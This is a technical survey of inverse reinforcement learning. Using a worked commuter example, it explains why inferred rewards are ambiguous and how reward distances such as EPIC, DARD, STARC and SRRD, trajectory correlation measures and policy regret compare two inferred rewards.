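# Comparing inferred rewards by reward distance and by policy regret

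## Why inferred rewards are ambiguous and how two of them can be compared

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. An algorithm takes a record of what a person, an animal or a machine did, and looks for a reward function (a rule that gives a number to every step the agent might take) that would explain the behaviour. Related methods ask people to compare two courses of action, then look for a reward function that fits their choices. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write a goal down by hand, and biologists have used them to study animals. Economists have a similar idea, called revealed preference.

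Usually, many reward functions fit the same record of behavior equally well. Two inferred rewards can have very different values but lead to the same actions, or similar values but lead to opposite actions, so comparing the raw values does not show whether the rewards agree. Researchers have developed two families of measures to compare them, reward distances and regret, which can give different results.

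### A commuter's choices as a Markov decision process

Both families model choice over time as a Markov decision process. This process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

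Suppose a commuter starts each morning at home and can catch the bus, walk or drive. Walking and driving always get her to her desk on time. The bus gets her there on time four days in five and late on the other. Whatever she does at her desk, she then goes home and starts another morning. Her reward is 10 for a bus ride that arrives on time, 0 for one that arrives late, 6 for walking, 3 for driving and 0 for going home. The average reward for taking the bus is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8.

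A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the bus" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between walking and driving". The return of a policy, J(policy), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. With γ = 0.9 and one commute every two steps, always taking the bus earns 8 + 0.81 × 8 + 0.81² × 8 + …, or about 42.1. Always walking earns about 31.6 and always driving about 15.8. The optimal policy is the one with the highest return, here always taking the bus. J1 and J2 are the returns under two reward functions, R1 and R2 respectively.

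In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function, R, from its behavior. For example, he might see a woman catch the bus every morning, know how often it runs late, and have to work out her R from this information.

### Why the observer cannot find a single answer

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formally stated the problem and characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Under this reward every policy earns nothing, so all policies, including the daily bus ride, are optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls this answer "silly", but it is consistent with the data.

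Ruling out the zero reward does not reduce the ambiguity much. If the observer assumes that the commuter acts optimally and that the trip home earns nothing, he can infer from her behaviour only that the bus is worth at least as much to her as either of the other two options. Average values of 8, 6 and 3 for bus, walk and drive satisfy that, as do 8, 3 and 6, or 8, 7.9 and −400.

A longer record of behaviour does not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories (whole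 sequences of states and actions). They found that several rewards often fit equally well, even in the limit of infinite data. A reward is non-identifiable when the data cannot single it out.

### Three changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because three kinds of change to a reward function's values leave its policy ordering unchanged. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by their return in one environment.

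Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant c, giving R2 = c · R1. This also multiplies every return by c, so the order of the returns doesn't change.

Potential shaping picks any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and sets

R2(s, a, s') = R1(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along a trajectory. Over T steps from s₀ to s_T, summing over t from 0 to T − 1, the shaped return is

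Σ γᵗ [R1(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]

= Σ γᵗ R1(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + Σ [γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)]

= Σ γᵗ R1(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. For the commuter, let Φ be 5 at the desk (late or on time) and 0 at home. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for each arrival and subtracts 5 for each trip home. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5, which cancels the bonus. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

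S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average the same. R1 and R2 differ by S'-redistribution when, for every state s and action a,

E[R1(s, a, S')] = E[R2(s, a, S')],

where the transition function supplies the probabilities of the next state S'. The commuter's bus ride was worth 10 on time and 0 late. Change those numbers to 7 on time and 12 late, and the average is still 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 12 = 8. The new numbers look like the tastes of somebody who enjoys being late, yet they rank every policy as the old ones did, because she cannot choose whether the bus is late. S'-redistribution also allows any change at all to the reward of a move that never happens, such as walking and arriving late.

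S'-redistribution takes the transition function as completely known and fixed, so it is consistent with two earlier results that seem to rule it out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping and positive linear changes preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change may not, unless one assumes more about the environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) extended this in *Calculus on MDPs* by showing that shaping remains the only safe addition even given certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions. In the bus example, the original and redistributed rewards are interchangeable only for the old timetable. If the bus starts to run late every other day, it is worth 5 under the original reward, less than the walk, but 9.5 under the redistributed one.

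### The same best policy and the same ranking of policies

Two rewards can share an optimal policy but rank the other options differently. A second commuter might have average values of 8 for the bus, 3 for the walk and 6 for the drive. Both commuters ride the bus every day, but during a strike the first would walk and the second would drive. Gleave and colleagues use the same kind of example to warn about learned rewards. If a user ranks three states A > B > C and an agent learns A > C > B, the agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, then heads for C, the state the user likes least.

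The ranking of the three pure options does not determine the full policy ordering, because policies can randomise. For example, one policy might always walk, while another tosses a coin between taking the bus and driving. If the bus, walking and driving have values of 8, 6 and 3, always walking is better, with a value of 6 against an expected 5.5 for the coin toss. If the value of walking falls to 4, the coin toss is better, although the ranking of the three options is unchanged. The policy ordering therefore contains information about how much better one option is than another, as choices between lotteries do in utility theory.

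Requiring two rewards to have the same policy ordering is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards meet it in an environment if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state.

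A geometric picture helps explain why no fourth change exists. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each possible move, with later moves discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that move, so it is a linear function of the list. If two linear functions rank all the lists the same way, they can differ only by a positive factor and by terms that are equal for every policy. Shaping and S'-redistribution add exactly these terms.

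Sharing the optimal policies is a much looser condition. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows: R2 has the same optimal policies as R1 if and only if some function ψ of states satisfies

E[R2(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R1. Here ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. Optimal actions have to reach it and all other actions have to fall short, by any margin whatever. This is why −400 for driving was as good a guess as 3.

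Which of the two standards an inference can meet depends on the behavioural model, the observer's assumption about how behaviour arises from reward. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour can at best recover the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate show that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has rewards that share the same optimal policies but order policies differently. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action.

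If a commuter walks fairly often and almost never drives, her lapses show the observer something about the size of each gap. If he also knows β, the transitions and the discount, her exact probabilities determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is enough to give him the whole policy ordering. This result assumes that the data come from a Boltzmann-rational policy. Skalse and Abate themselves call that assumption unrealistic, and no real person fits the formula exactly.

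### Why subtracting the numbers fails, and what to do instead

Euclidean distance does not work for comparing two reward functions, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. It treats each function as a list of numbers, one for every move, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The commuter's original rewards of 10, 0, 6 and 3 (and zeros elsewhere) are about 1,192 away from the same rewards multiplied by 100, although both rank every policy identically. If her rewards are instead divided by 1,000, the result is only about 0.024 away from its own negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders, so one favours the bus and the other favours the car, her worst option.

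Hong and colleagues (2023) made this mistake when they studied how errors in the behavioural model affect the inferred reward. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, and Skalse and Abate criticise their results partly on that ground.

A reward distance removes the differences between two rewards that cannot affect behaviour, then measures what is left. EPIC removes shaping and scale, and STARC also removes S'-redistribution. A regret comparison measures how much return an agent loses, under one reward, by following the policy that is best for the other.

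In a benchmark the choice between them is fairly easy, because the designers usually know the true reward and so know which reward to score by. They can train a policy on the inferred reward and score it by the true one. Gleave and colleagues still find faults with this method. Training takes a lot of computation, a low score may mean that the training failed and not that the reward was wrong, and a high score is evidence only about the test environment.

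Outside benchmarks, a true reward is rarely available, so researchers can only compare inferred rewards with one another, whether from two people, two sessions with one person, or two datasets. Regret can then be measured as the loss under R1 or the loss under R2, and no fact determines which one counts. Numerical differences between the two rewards are also hard to interpret. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour can infer different rewards from two months of data on the same commuter merely because it picked two different members of the large set of rewards under which the commuter's behaviour is optimal.

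Gleave and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to cluster rewards from different methods or data, and putting more trust in the larger clusters because several methods produced similar rewards. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but methods that share a wrong behavioural model could also produce similar rewards.

The two measures give different results for the two bus-riders. While the buses run, each rider loses nothing by following the other's best policy, so their regret is zero in both directions. A distance that depends on the full policy ordering is above zero, because one would rather walk than drive and the other would not. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) distinguishes imitating an agent from understanding its preferences. Someone who only wants to imitate an agent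 doesn't need to recover its real preferences, as long as the inferred ones help with imitation. Someone who wants to understand what the agent is after does need them, and for that purpose the zero regret between the two riders would be misleading.

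## How canonicalised reward distances are computed

The four main reward distances, EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD, work in three steps. First, canonicalisation replaces each reward with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour. Normalisation then divides this version by its size, so that multiplying a reward by 100 makes no difference. The last step measures how far apart the two resulting rewards are. The distances differ mainly in the first step, both in which changes they remove and in which reward values they need to remove them.

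Each of the four is a pseudometric, meaning it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and can be zero for two different rewards. Gleave and colleagues give a practical use for the triangle inequality. If querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, benchmark designers can query it a limited number of times and build a proxy within ε of it. Any learned reward is then at most ε further from the true reward than from the proxy, and using the proxy takes few resources.

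### EPIC: averaging over every conceivable move

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) came first. Its user picks a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Let S and S' be two independent draws from D_S, and A a draw from D_A. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

To see what each term does, suppose somebody has shaped R with a potential Φ, so that the reward for every move from x to y contains an extra γΦ(y) − Φ(x). Write Φ̄ for the average potential under D_S. The four terms then contain these extras:

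- R(s, a, s') contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
- γE[R(s', A, S')] contains γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s'), which cancels the potential of the state the agent reaches.
- −E[R(s, A, S')] contains −γΦ̄ + Φ(s), which cancels the potential of the state the agent leaves.
- −γE[R(S, A, S')] contains −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄, which cancels the averages that the previous two terms brought in.

The extras add up to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

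The commuter's world has three states (home, at the desk on time, at the desk late) and three actions, which make 27 conceivable moves, all weighted equally. Her rewards average 2.11 over the nine moves that start at home, 0 over the moves that start at either desk state, and 0.70 overall. The canonical value of an on-time bus ride is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2.11 − 0.9 × 0.70, or about 7.26. Under the shaping from the previous section, which gives both desk states a potential of 5, the same ride earns 14.5 and the three averages become 5.11, −2 and 0.37. Its canonical value is then 14.5 + 0.9 × (−2) − 5.11 − 0.9 × 0.37, which is also about 7.26.

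EPIC then draws moves from a coverage distribution and computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards on those moves. This distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the rewards. It is 0 if they are perfectly positively correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

Correlation ignores scale, so this one formula both normalises and measures. Let X and Y be the two canonical rewards of a random move, and let ‖X‖ = √E[X²], which is an L2 norm weighted by the probability of each move. If X and Y both average zero, then ρ = E[XY]/(‖X‖‖Y‖), and expanding the square gives

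‖X/‖X‖ − Y/‖Y‖‖² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ.

Half the L2 distance between the normalised canonical rewards is therefore ½√(2 − 2ρ) = √((1 − ρ)/2), which is the Pearson distance. Gleave and colleagues stated this without proof. Skalse and colleagues later proved it and noticed that it requires the canonical rewards to average zero. This is guaranteed only if the coverage distribution draws S, A and S' independently, exactly as the canonicalisation does. In coverage taken from real episodes, each state depends on the one before, so the identity holds only after subtracting each reward's mean.

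Only 10 of the commuter's 27 moves can happen, but EPIC also needs a reward for the other 17, such as walking to work and arriving late. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include them because a move that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. They also show that if the reward for going from x to x' by action u changes by λ, the correction that EPIC adds to R changes by at most λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x'). Adding 9 to the commuter's reward for walking and arriving late would change the correction by up to 1.3. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions, under which no single move has much weight.

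EPIC does not remove S'-redistribution. With all 27 moves weighted equally, it puts the commuter's original reward about 0.53 away from the redistributed one (7 for an on-time bus and 12 for a late one). The two rewards are interchangeable only for the old timetable, so it is reasonable for a distance computed without the timetable to separate them. For someone who cares only about the current timetable, the 0.53 reflects a difference that doesn't matter.

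Gleave and colleagues also tried a distance without a canonical form, called Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC). It starts from the smallest Lᵖ distance (the p-th root of the average p-th power of the differences) between R2 and any reward that differs from R1 only by scaling and shaping. This distance grows with the scale of R2, so they divide it by the same distance computed with the all-zero reward in place of R1. They vary only R1 because varying both rewards would make all distances vanish, since every reward can be scaled down until it is almost zero.

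NPEC ranges from 0 to 1, but swapping R1 and R2 can change it, so it is not a pseudometric. Outside small environments, the search needs gradient descent, which may not find the closest reward. This can make both the numerator and the denominator too large, so the ratio can be too high or too low.

### DARD: next states from a transition model

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) criticises EPIC because computing it for a home robot involves evaluating the reward for teleporting across the room. A hand-written reward function may assign this move a sensible value, but a learned one probably assigns arbitrary values to such moves because its training data contain none of them, and those values affect the distance. Wulfe and colleagues accept that if nobody knows how the environment works, two rewards that differ only on such moves could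 fairly count as different. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is for cases where a transition model T is available or can be learned.

DARD keeps EPIC's four terms but draws the next states from the model:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here A comes from D_A as before, and S' and S'' are states that T predicts after taking A in s and s' respectively. The second and third terms therefore use only moves that the robot could make. Shaping still cancels, because on average the first three terms together leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S') and the fourth leaves the negative of that. The last step, as in EPIC, is to take the Pearson distance between the canonicalised rewards.

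The last term can include rewards for moves that do not quite fit the model, as Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot stands on tile 0 in a row of tiles and steps right to tile 1. If the draw for A is "left", then S' is tile −1, one step left of where the robot started, and S'' is tile 0, one step left of where it arrived. The last term then includes the reward for stepping left from tile −1 and landing on tile 0, which is to its right. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such moves are still much closer to real ones than EPIC's are, and they found learned rewards fairly insensitive to the small errors that result.

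Skalse and colleagues have three objections to DARD:

- The canonical reward need not be a shaped version of the original. A shaping term is a function of s' plus a function of s, whereas DARD's last term depends on s and s' jointly. It is therefore unclear whether the canonical reward ranks policies as the original did. Canonicalising a second time can even change the result again.
- DARD can still depend on impossible moves, although it uses a transition model. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible move and favour different actions on the impossible ones. All policies earn zero under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.
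- Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound, so a small DARD distance comes with no guarantee about behaviour.

The counterexample in the second objection relies on a coverage distribution that includes impossible moves. If the distribution covered only possible moves, both canonical rewards would be zero everywhere. Restricting coverage this way does not work in general, because in the row of tiles even an ordinary step to the right brings in an impossible move through the last term.

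The other two objections concern properties that nobody has proved. DARD gives a distance of zero to any two rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, but it may also give zero, or close to it, to two rewards for which different behaviour is optimal. Skalse and colleagues raise this as a worry but give no example of such a pair.

### STARC: the values of one fixed policy

STARC, short for STAndardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. Skalse and colleagues build each member from three parts:

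- A canonicalisation function c. It must be linear, c(R) may differ from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by those two changes.
- A norm n, which measures the size of a canonical reward. Dividing c(R) by n(c(R)) gives the standardised reward s(R). If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.
- A metric m, which must stay within constant factors of some norm. The distance is d(R1, R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2)).

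The formulas for EPIC and DARD do not qualify as canonicalisation functions in this sense, because they leave S'-redistribution in place.

Skalse and colleagues explain the construction geometrically. A reward function is a list of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Shaping and S'-redistribution move the point within a flat subspace. A canonicalisation function collapses the directions of that subspace and leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For the commuter, this reduces 27 dimensions to 6. Dividing by the norm then puts every reward except the zero reward on the surface of a ball, and m measures the distance between two points on that surface.

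The easiest canonicalisation function to compute is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Pick any policy π, and let V^π(s) be the return that π earns under R when it starts from s. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

where S' comes from the true transition function. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. Shaping R with Φ lowers V^π(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the two value terms undo it. What remains is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of a.

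The commuter's average rewards from home are 8 for the bus, 6 for the walk and 3 for the drive. If π chooses among these three actions at random, the mean is 5.67. VAL then gives 2.33 for the bus, 0.33 for the walk, −2.67 for the drive and 0 for the trip home. The shaped version and the version that gives 7 for an on-time bus and 12 for a late one produce exactly the same numbers.

The second commuter from the previous section likes driving better than walking, with averages of 8, 3 and 6. Her canonical rewards are 2.33, −2.67 and 0.33. With the L2 norm for both n and m, the distance between the two commuters is 1.19, on a scale from 0 to 2. If π is "always take the bus", the canonical rewards are 0, −2 and −5 for the first commuter and 0, −5 and −2 for the second, and the distance falls to 0.79. Both calculations are correct, so a VAL distance means little unless its author also reports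 the policy. Two rewards must also be canonicalised with the same policy before they are compared.

The minimal canonicalisation avoids this choice by picking the reward with the smallest norm among all those that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any weighted L2 norm there is exactly one such reward, the component of R orthogonal to the subspace of these changes. For other norms, there may be none or several. The minimal canonicalisation gives tighter regret bounds than other canonicalisations, but it is harder to compute in large environments.

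There is also a choice of norm. L1 adds up the absolute values of the rewards, L2 takes the square root of the sum of squares, and L∞ takes the largest absolute value. Each has versions that weight some moves more heavily. The return range, which is the best policy's return minus the worst's, is also a norm on canonical rewards, because after c is applied only the zero reward gives every policy the same return. The first commuter's return range is 42.1 − 15.8 = 26.3, and dividing her reward by it makes the returns of her best and worst policies differ by exactly 1. Distances based on different norms are not on a common scale. With π random, the distance between the two commuters is 1.13 under L1 and 1.19 under L2.

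In small environments, a computer can calculate STARC distances exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. In large or continuous ones, Skalse and colleagues suggest fixing a policy π, training a neural network to approximate V^π, and estimating the averages from sampled transitions. This requires sampling from the environment but not an explicit model of it. They also tested a variant, VALPotential, which uses R(s, a, s') − V^π(s) + γV^π(s') without averaging over S', and therefore removes only shaping.

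### SRRD: records with most moves missing

Researchers often have no reward function to query, only a record of moves and their rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a 10 × 10 grid to illustrate how few of the conceivable moves such a record may contain. The grid has 100 states and so at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them.

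The usual estimate of EPIC works poorly when transitions are missing from the data. To estimate the average reward for leaving s', it takes a batch of state-action pairs, sums the rewards for going from s' to each state in the batch, and divides by the batch size. If most of those transitions are missing, they add nothing to the sum but still count towards the divisor, so some of the shaping remains.

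Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states. Every reward was 1 plus random shaping, so every canonical reward should have been zero. They computed the canonical reward of one move 1,000 times, drawing new random potentials each time. The standard deviation was 0 when the data included every move, 2.84 when about a third of the moves were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

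Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over states that actually follow one another. Let S₁ be the states that follow s', S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s, S₃ all the states in which recorded moves begin, and S₄ the states that follow those. Putting these sets into EPIC's formula gives

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

The four sets have different average potentials, so shaping no longer cancels. It leaves γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) on average. SRRD adds one more term for each of these leftovers:

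E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)],

where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. Each new term begins in one of the four sets and cancels its leftover potential. Two of the new terms end in S₅ and two in S₆, with opposite signs, so the potentials of these end states cancel as well. SRRD then uses the Pearson distance, like EPIC and DARD.

Six of the eight terms in the full formula use moves from a state to one that naturally follows it, and the record probably contains many such moves. The last two terms, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, can pair states with no move between them. The record will still contain some of the moves these two terms use, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

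Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much shaping remains when moves are missing. The theorem applies to two rewards that differ only by shaping and have the same recorded moves, and it assumes that almost none of the natural moves are missing. As a fraction of the largest value a canonical reward could take, the remaining shaping is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward.

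SRRD's advantage over DARD in this theorem is weaker than it looks. The theorem limits surviving shaping to a fraction of the largest possible canonical reward, which is Z times the number of terms in the formula (four for DARD and eight for SRRD). Multiplying each fraction by that maximum gives the same limit for both, 8M/3. SRRD's fraction is smaller only because its formula has more terms, so the argument for preferring it to DARD has to come from simulations.

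Nyanhongo and colleagues did not build on STARC because its VAL canonicalisation needs value functions. They call this "somewhat contradictory" in a method meant to save the computation of training policies, because evaluating a policy is also iterative and can take about as much as learning one.

VAL evaluates one fixed policy and optimises none, so there is no risk of failed training. The policy can be as simple as choosing actions at random, but Skalse and colleagues require that it not change during the calculation. In a small environment, the calculation also takes little compute. V^π(s) is the sum of the rewards for all moves, each multiplied by how often π makes that move after starting from s, with later moves discounted. These frequencies do not depend on the reward, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them for every reward function.

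The complaint is stronger in large environments, where each reward function needs its own neural network to approximate V^π, and errors in that network affect the distance. SRRD is also slow to compute. With 1,000 transitions to canonicalise and a batch of 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, it takes on the order of a billion steps, as does DARD, while EPIC takes on the order of a million.

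### Measures that compare whole trajectories

A policy maximises returns, so a natural way to compare two rewards is by the returns they give to the same trajectories. Researchers first did this with scatter plots of one reward's returns against another's. Gleave and colleagues later turned the idea into a distance called episode return correlation (ERC), which is the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns.

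The commuter's morning, from home to the desk and back, can go four ways: an on-time bus, a late bus, a walk or a drive. Under the first commuter's reward, the returns are 10, 0, 6 and 3. The second commuter values the bus outcomes the same but swaps the values of walking and driving, so her returns are 10, 0, 3 and 6. The correlation between the two sets of returns is 0.84, which gives an ERC distance of 0.29.

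Shaping does not affect ERC if all trajectories start in the same state and either end in the same state or continue forever with discounting. Gleave and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when the starting state varies. Suppose some trajectories start at X and others at Y, and both rewards are shaped with a potential of c at X and zero elsewhere. Every return from X then falls by c. If c is very large, the starting state accounts for nearly all the variation in both sets of returns, so the distance approaches 0 however much the original rewards differed. If c has opposite signs for the two rewards, the distance approaches 1.

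The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares only the order of the returns. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) credits it to Muslimani and colleagues and uses it to score learned rewards against a true one. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rewards' rankings of trajectories that share a starting state. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the two rewards put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means full agreement. The two commuters agree on five of the six pairs of mornings and disagree about walking and driving, so their coefficient is 0.67.

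Using only the order makes the coefficient robust to scale but loses some information about the size of the gaps. Lowering the first commuter's reward for walking from 6 to 4 changes her ranking of policies but not the order of the four mornings. Longer trajectories recover some of this information. Over two days, walking twice returns 10.86 at the old value and 7.24 at the new one. An on-time bus followed by a late one returns 10 either way, so the order of the two trajectories flips.

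S'-redistribution affects both trajectory measures. If the reward is 7 for an on-time bus and 12 for a late one, the returns for the four mornings are 7, 12, 6 and 3. Between this reward and the original, the coefficient is 0 and the ERC distance is 0.83, even though the two rewards rank all policies identically. This happens because a policy's return averages over whether the bus is late, while a single trajectory includes only one outcome.

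Both measures also depend on the trajectories used to compute them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 trajectories collected at various stages of training a policy on the true reward, so the set included both bad and good behaviour according to the true reward. Someone comparing two inferred rewards has no true reward to train on and has to get trajectories another way.

| Measure | What it ignores | What it needs to know |
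|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Positive scaling, potential shaping | Rewards for all conceivable moves, including impossible ones; distributions over states, actions and moves |
| NPEC | Positive scaling, potential shaping | A coverage distribution; a search through equivalent rewards |
| DARD | Positive scaling, potential shaping | A transition model; rewards for possible moves and some impossible ones close to them |
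| STARC with VAL | Positive scaling, potential shaping, S'-redistribution | Samples from the environment; the values of one fixed policy under each reward |
| SRRD | Positive scaling, potential shaping (approximately, if moves are missing) | A record of moves with their rewards, and which states follow which |
| Episode return correlation | Positive scaling; potential shaping if the start is fixed and the end is fixed or infinitely far off | Returns of the same trajectories under both rewards |
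| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Any change that keeps the order of the trajectories | Trajectories that share a starting state, and their order under both rewards |

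## How regret between two inferred rewards is measured

Regret is the return lost under one reward by following the best policy for the other. Measuring it therefore requires finding a best policy, which none of the measures in the previous section requires.

### Optimal-policy regret has two directions

Let π1 be an optimal policy for R1 and π2 an optimal policy for R2. Optimal-policy regret is then a pair of numbers:

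regret under R1 = J1(π1) − J1(π2)

regret under R2 = J2(π2) − J2(π1).

Neither can be negative, because no policy earns more than π1 under R1 or more than π2 under R2.

The commuter's average rewards are 8 for the bus, 6 for the walk and 3 for the drive, and an algorithm infers 50, 90 and 40 for her hypothetical neighbour. She takes the bus and he walks. If she walked too, her return would fall from 42.1 to 31.6, a loss of 10.5. If he took the bus, his would fall from 473.7 to 263.2, a loss of 210.5. These losses cannot be compared directly, because the algorithm could have put his reward on any scale. Dividing each loss by the range of possible returns under the same reward (26.3 for her, 263.2 for him) removes the scale and gives 0.4 and 0.8. This normalised regret is 0 when the other person's policy is as good as one's own and 1 when it is the worst available.

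The return range depends on that worst policy, even if nobody would follow it. An inferred reward of −400 for the commuter's drive would fit her record of bus rides as well as 3 does, but it would lower her normalised regret for walking from 0.4 to 0.005. Normalised regret can therefore be tiny just because one of the rewards includes a disastrous option that neither policy takes.

Regret between two inferred rewards can be measured in either direction, and neither direction has priority, so there are several ways to report the result. Suppose the two rewards above are rival inferences about one person, and one of them is right. Walking loses 0.4 if the first reward is right, and taking the bus loses 0.8 if the second is right, so reporting both numbers shows that walking is the safer policy.

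The mean, 0.6, is the expected loss from following the wrong reward's policy when each reward is equally likely to be the right one. Taking the mean treats a tenth of one reward's return range as equal to a tenth of the other's. If the rewards belong to two different people, this is a comparison of their welfare that nothing in the data supports.

The maximum, 0.8, is an upper bound on the loss whichever reward is right. Calculating it doesn't require the probability that each reward is right, but the maximum doesn't show whether the loss in the other direction is also 0.8 or close to zero.

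### Ties and noisily optimal policies

The definition may not give a single value for regret when the inferred reward has more than one optimal policy. Suppose an algorithm infers 8 for the bus, 3 for the walk and 8 for the drive. Always taking the bus, always driving and any mixture of the two are all optimal. Under the commuter's own reward, always taking the bus loses nothing, so its regret is 0, while always driving loses the entire return range, so its regret is 1. The regret could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and in practice it might depend on an arbitrary detail of the training program, such as the order in which it lists the actions.

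Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the gap by assuming the worst. Their measure is the largest loss under r that any optimal policy for the other reward, r̂, can cause:

d(r, r̂) = sup over π optimal for r̂ of max over s, h of |V*(s; r) − V^π(s; r)|,

where V* is the best value obtainable from state s at time step h, and V^π is the value that π obtains from there. This is stricter than a difference in J, which counts only what happens from the usual starting states. A policy can have a high J and still do badly from a state that it never visits.

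A constant reward is the extreme case of a tie. In a world that never ends, like the commuter's, it makes every policy optimal, just as the zero reward does, so regret measured under it is always zero. Regret measured under the other reward depends on which of the tied policies one picks. If one picks the policy that is best for the other reward, the constant reward has zero regret with every reward, although it contains no information about anyone's preferences. Under the rule of Metelli and colleagues, regret measured under the other reward is as large as it can be. The constant reward's return range is also zero, so normalising the regret measured under it means dividing zero by zero, and the analyst has to set the result by convention.

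Constant rewards turn up in practice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that constant rewards satisfy the linear constraints that define compatibility with the data, so a solver may return one unless the user adds further conditions.

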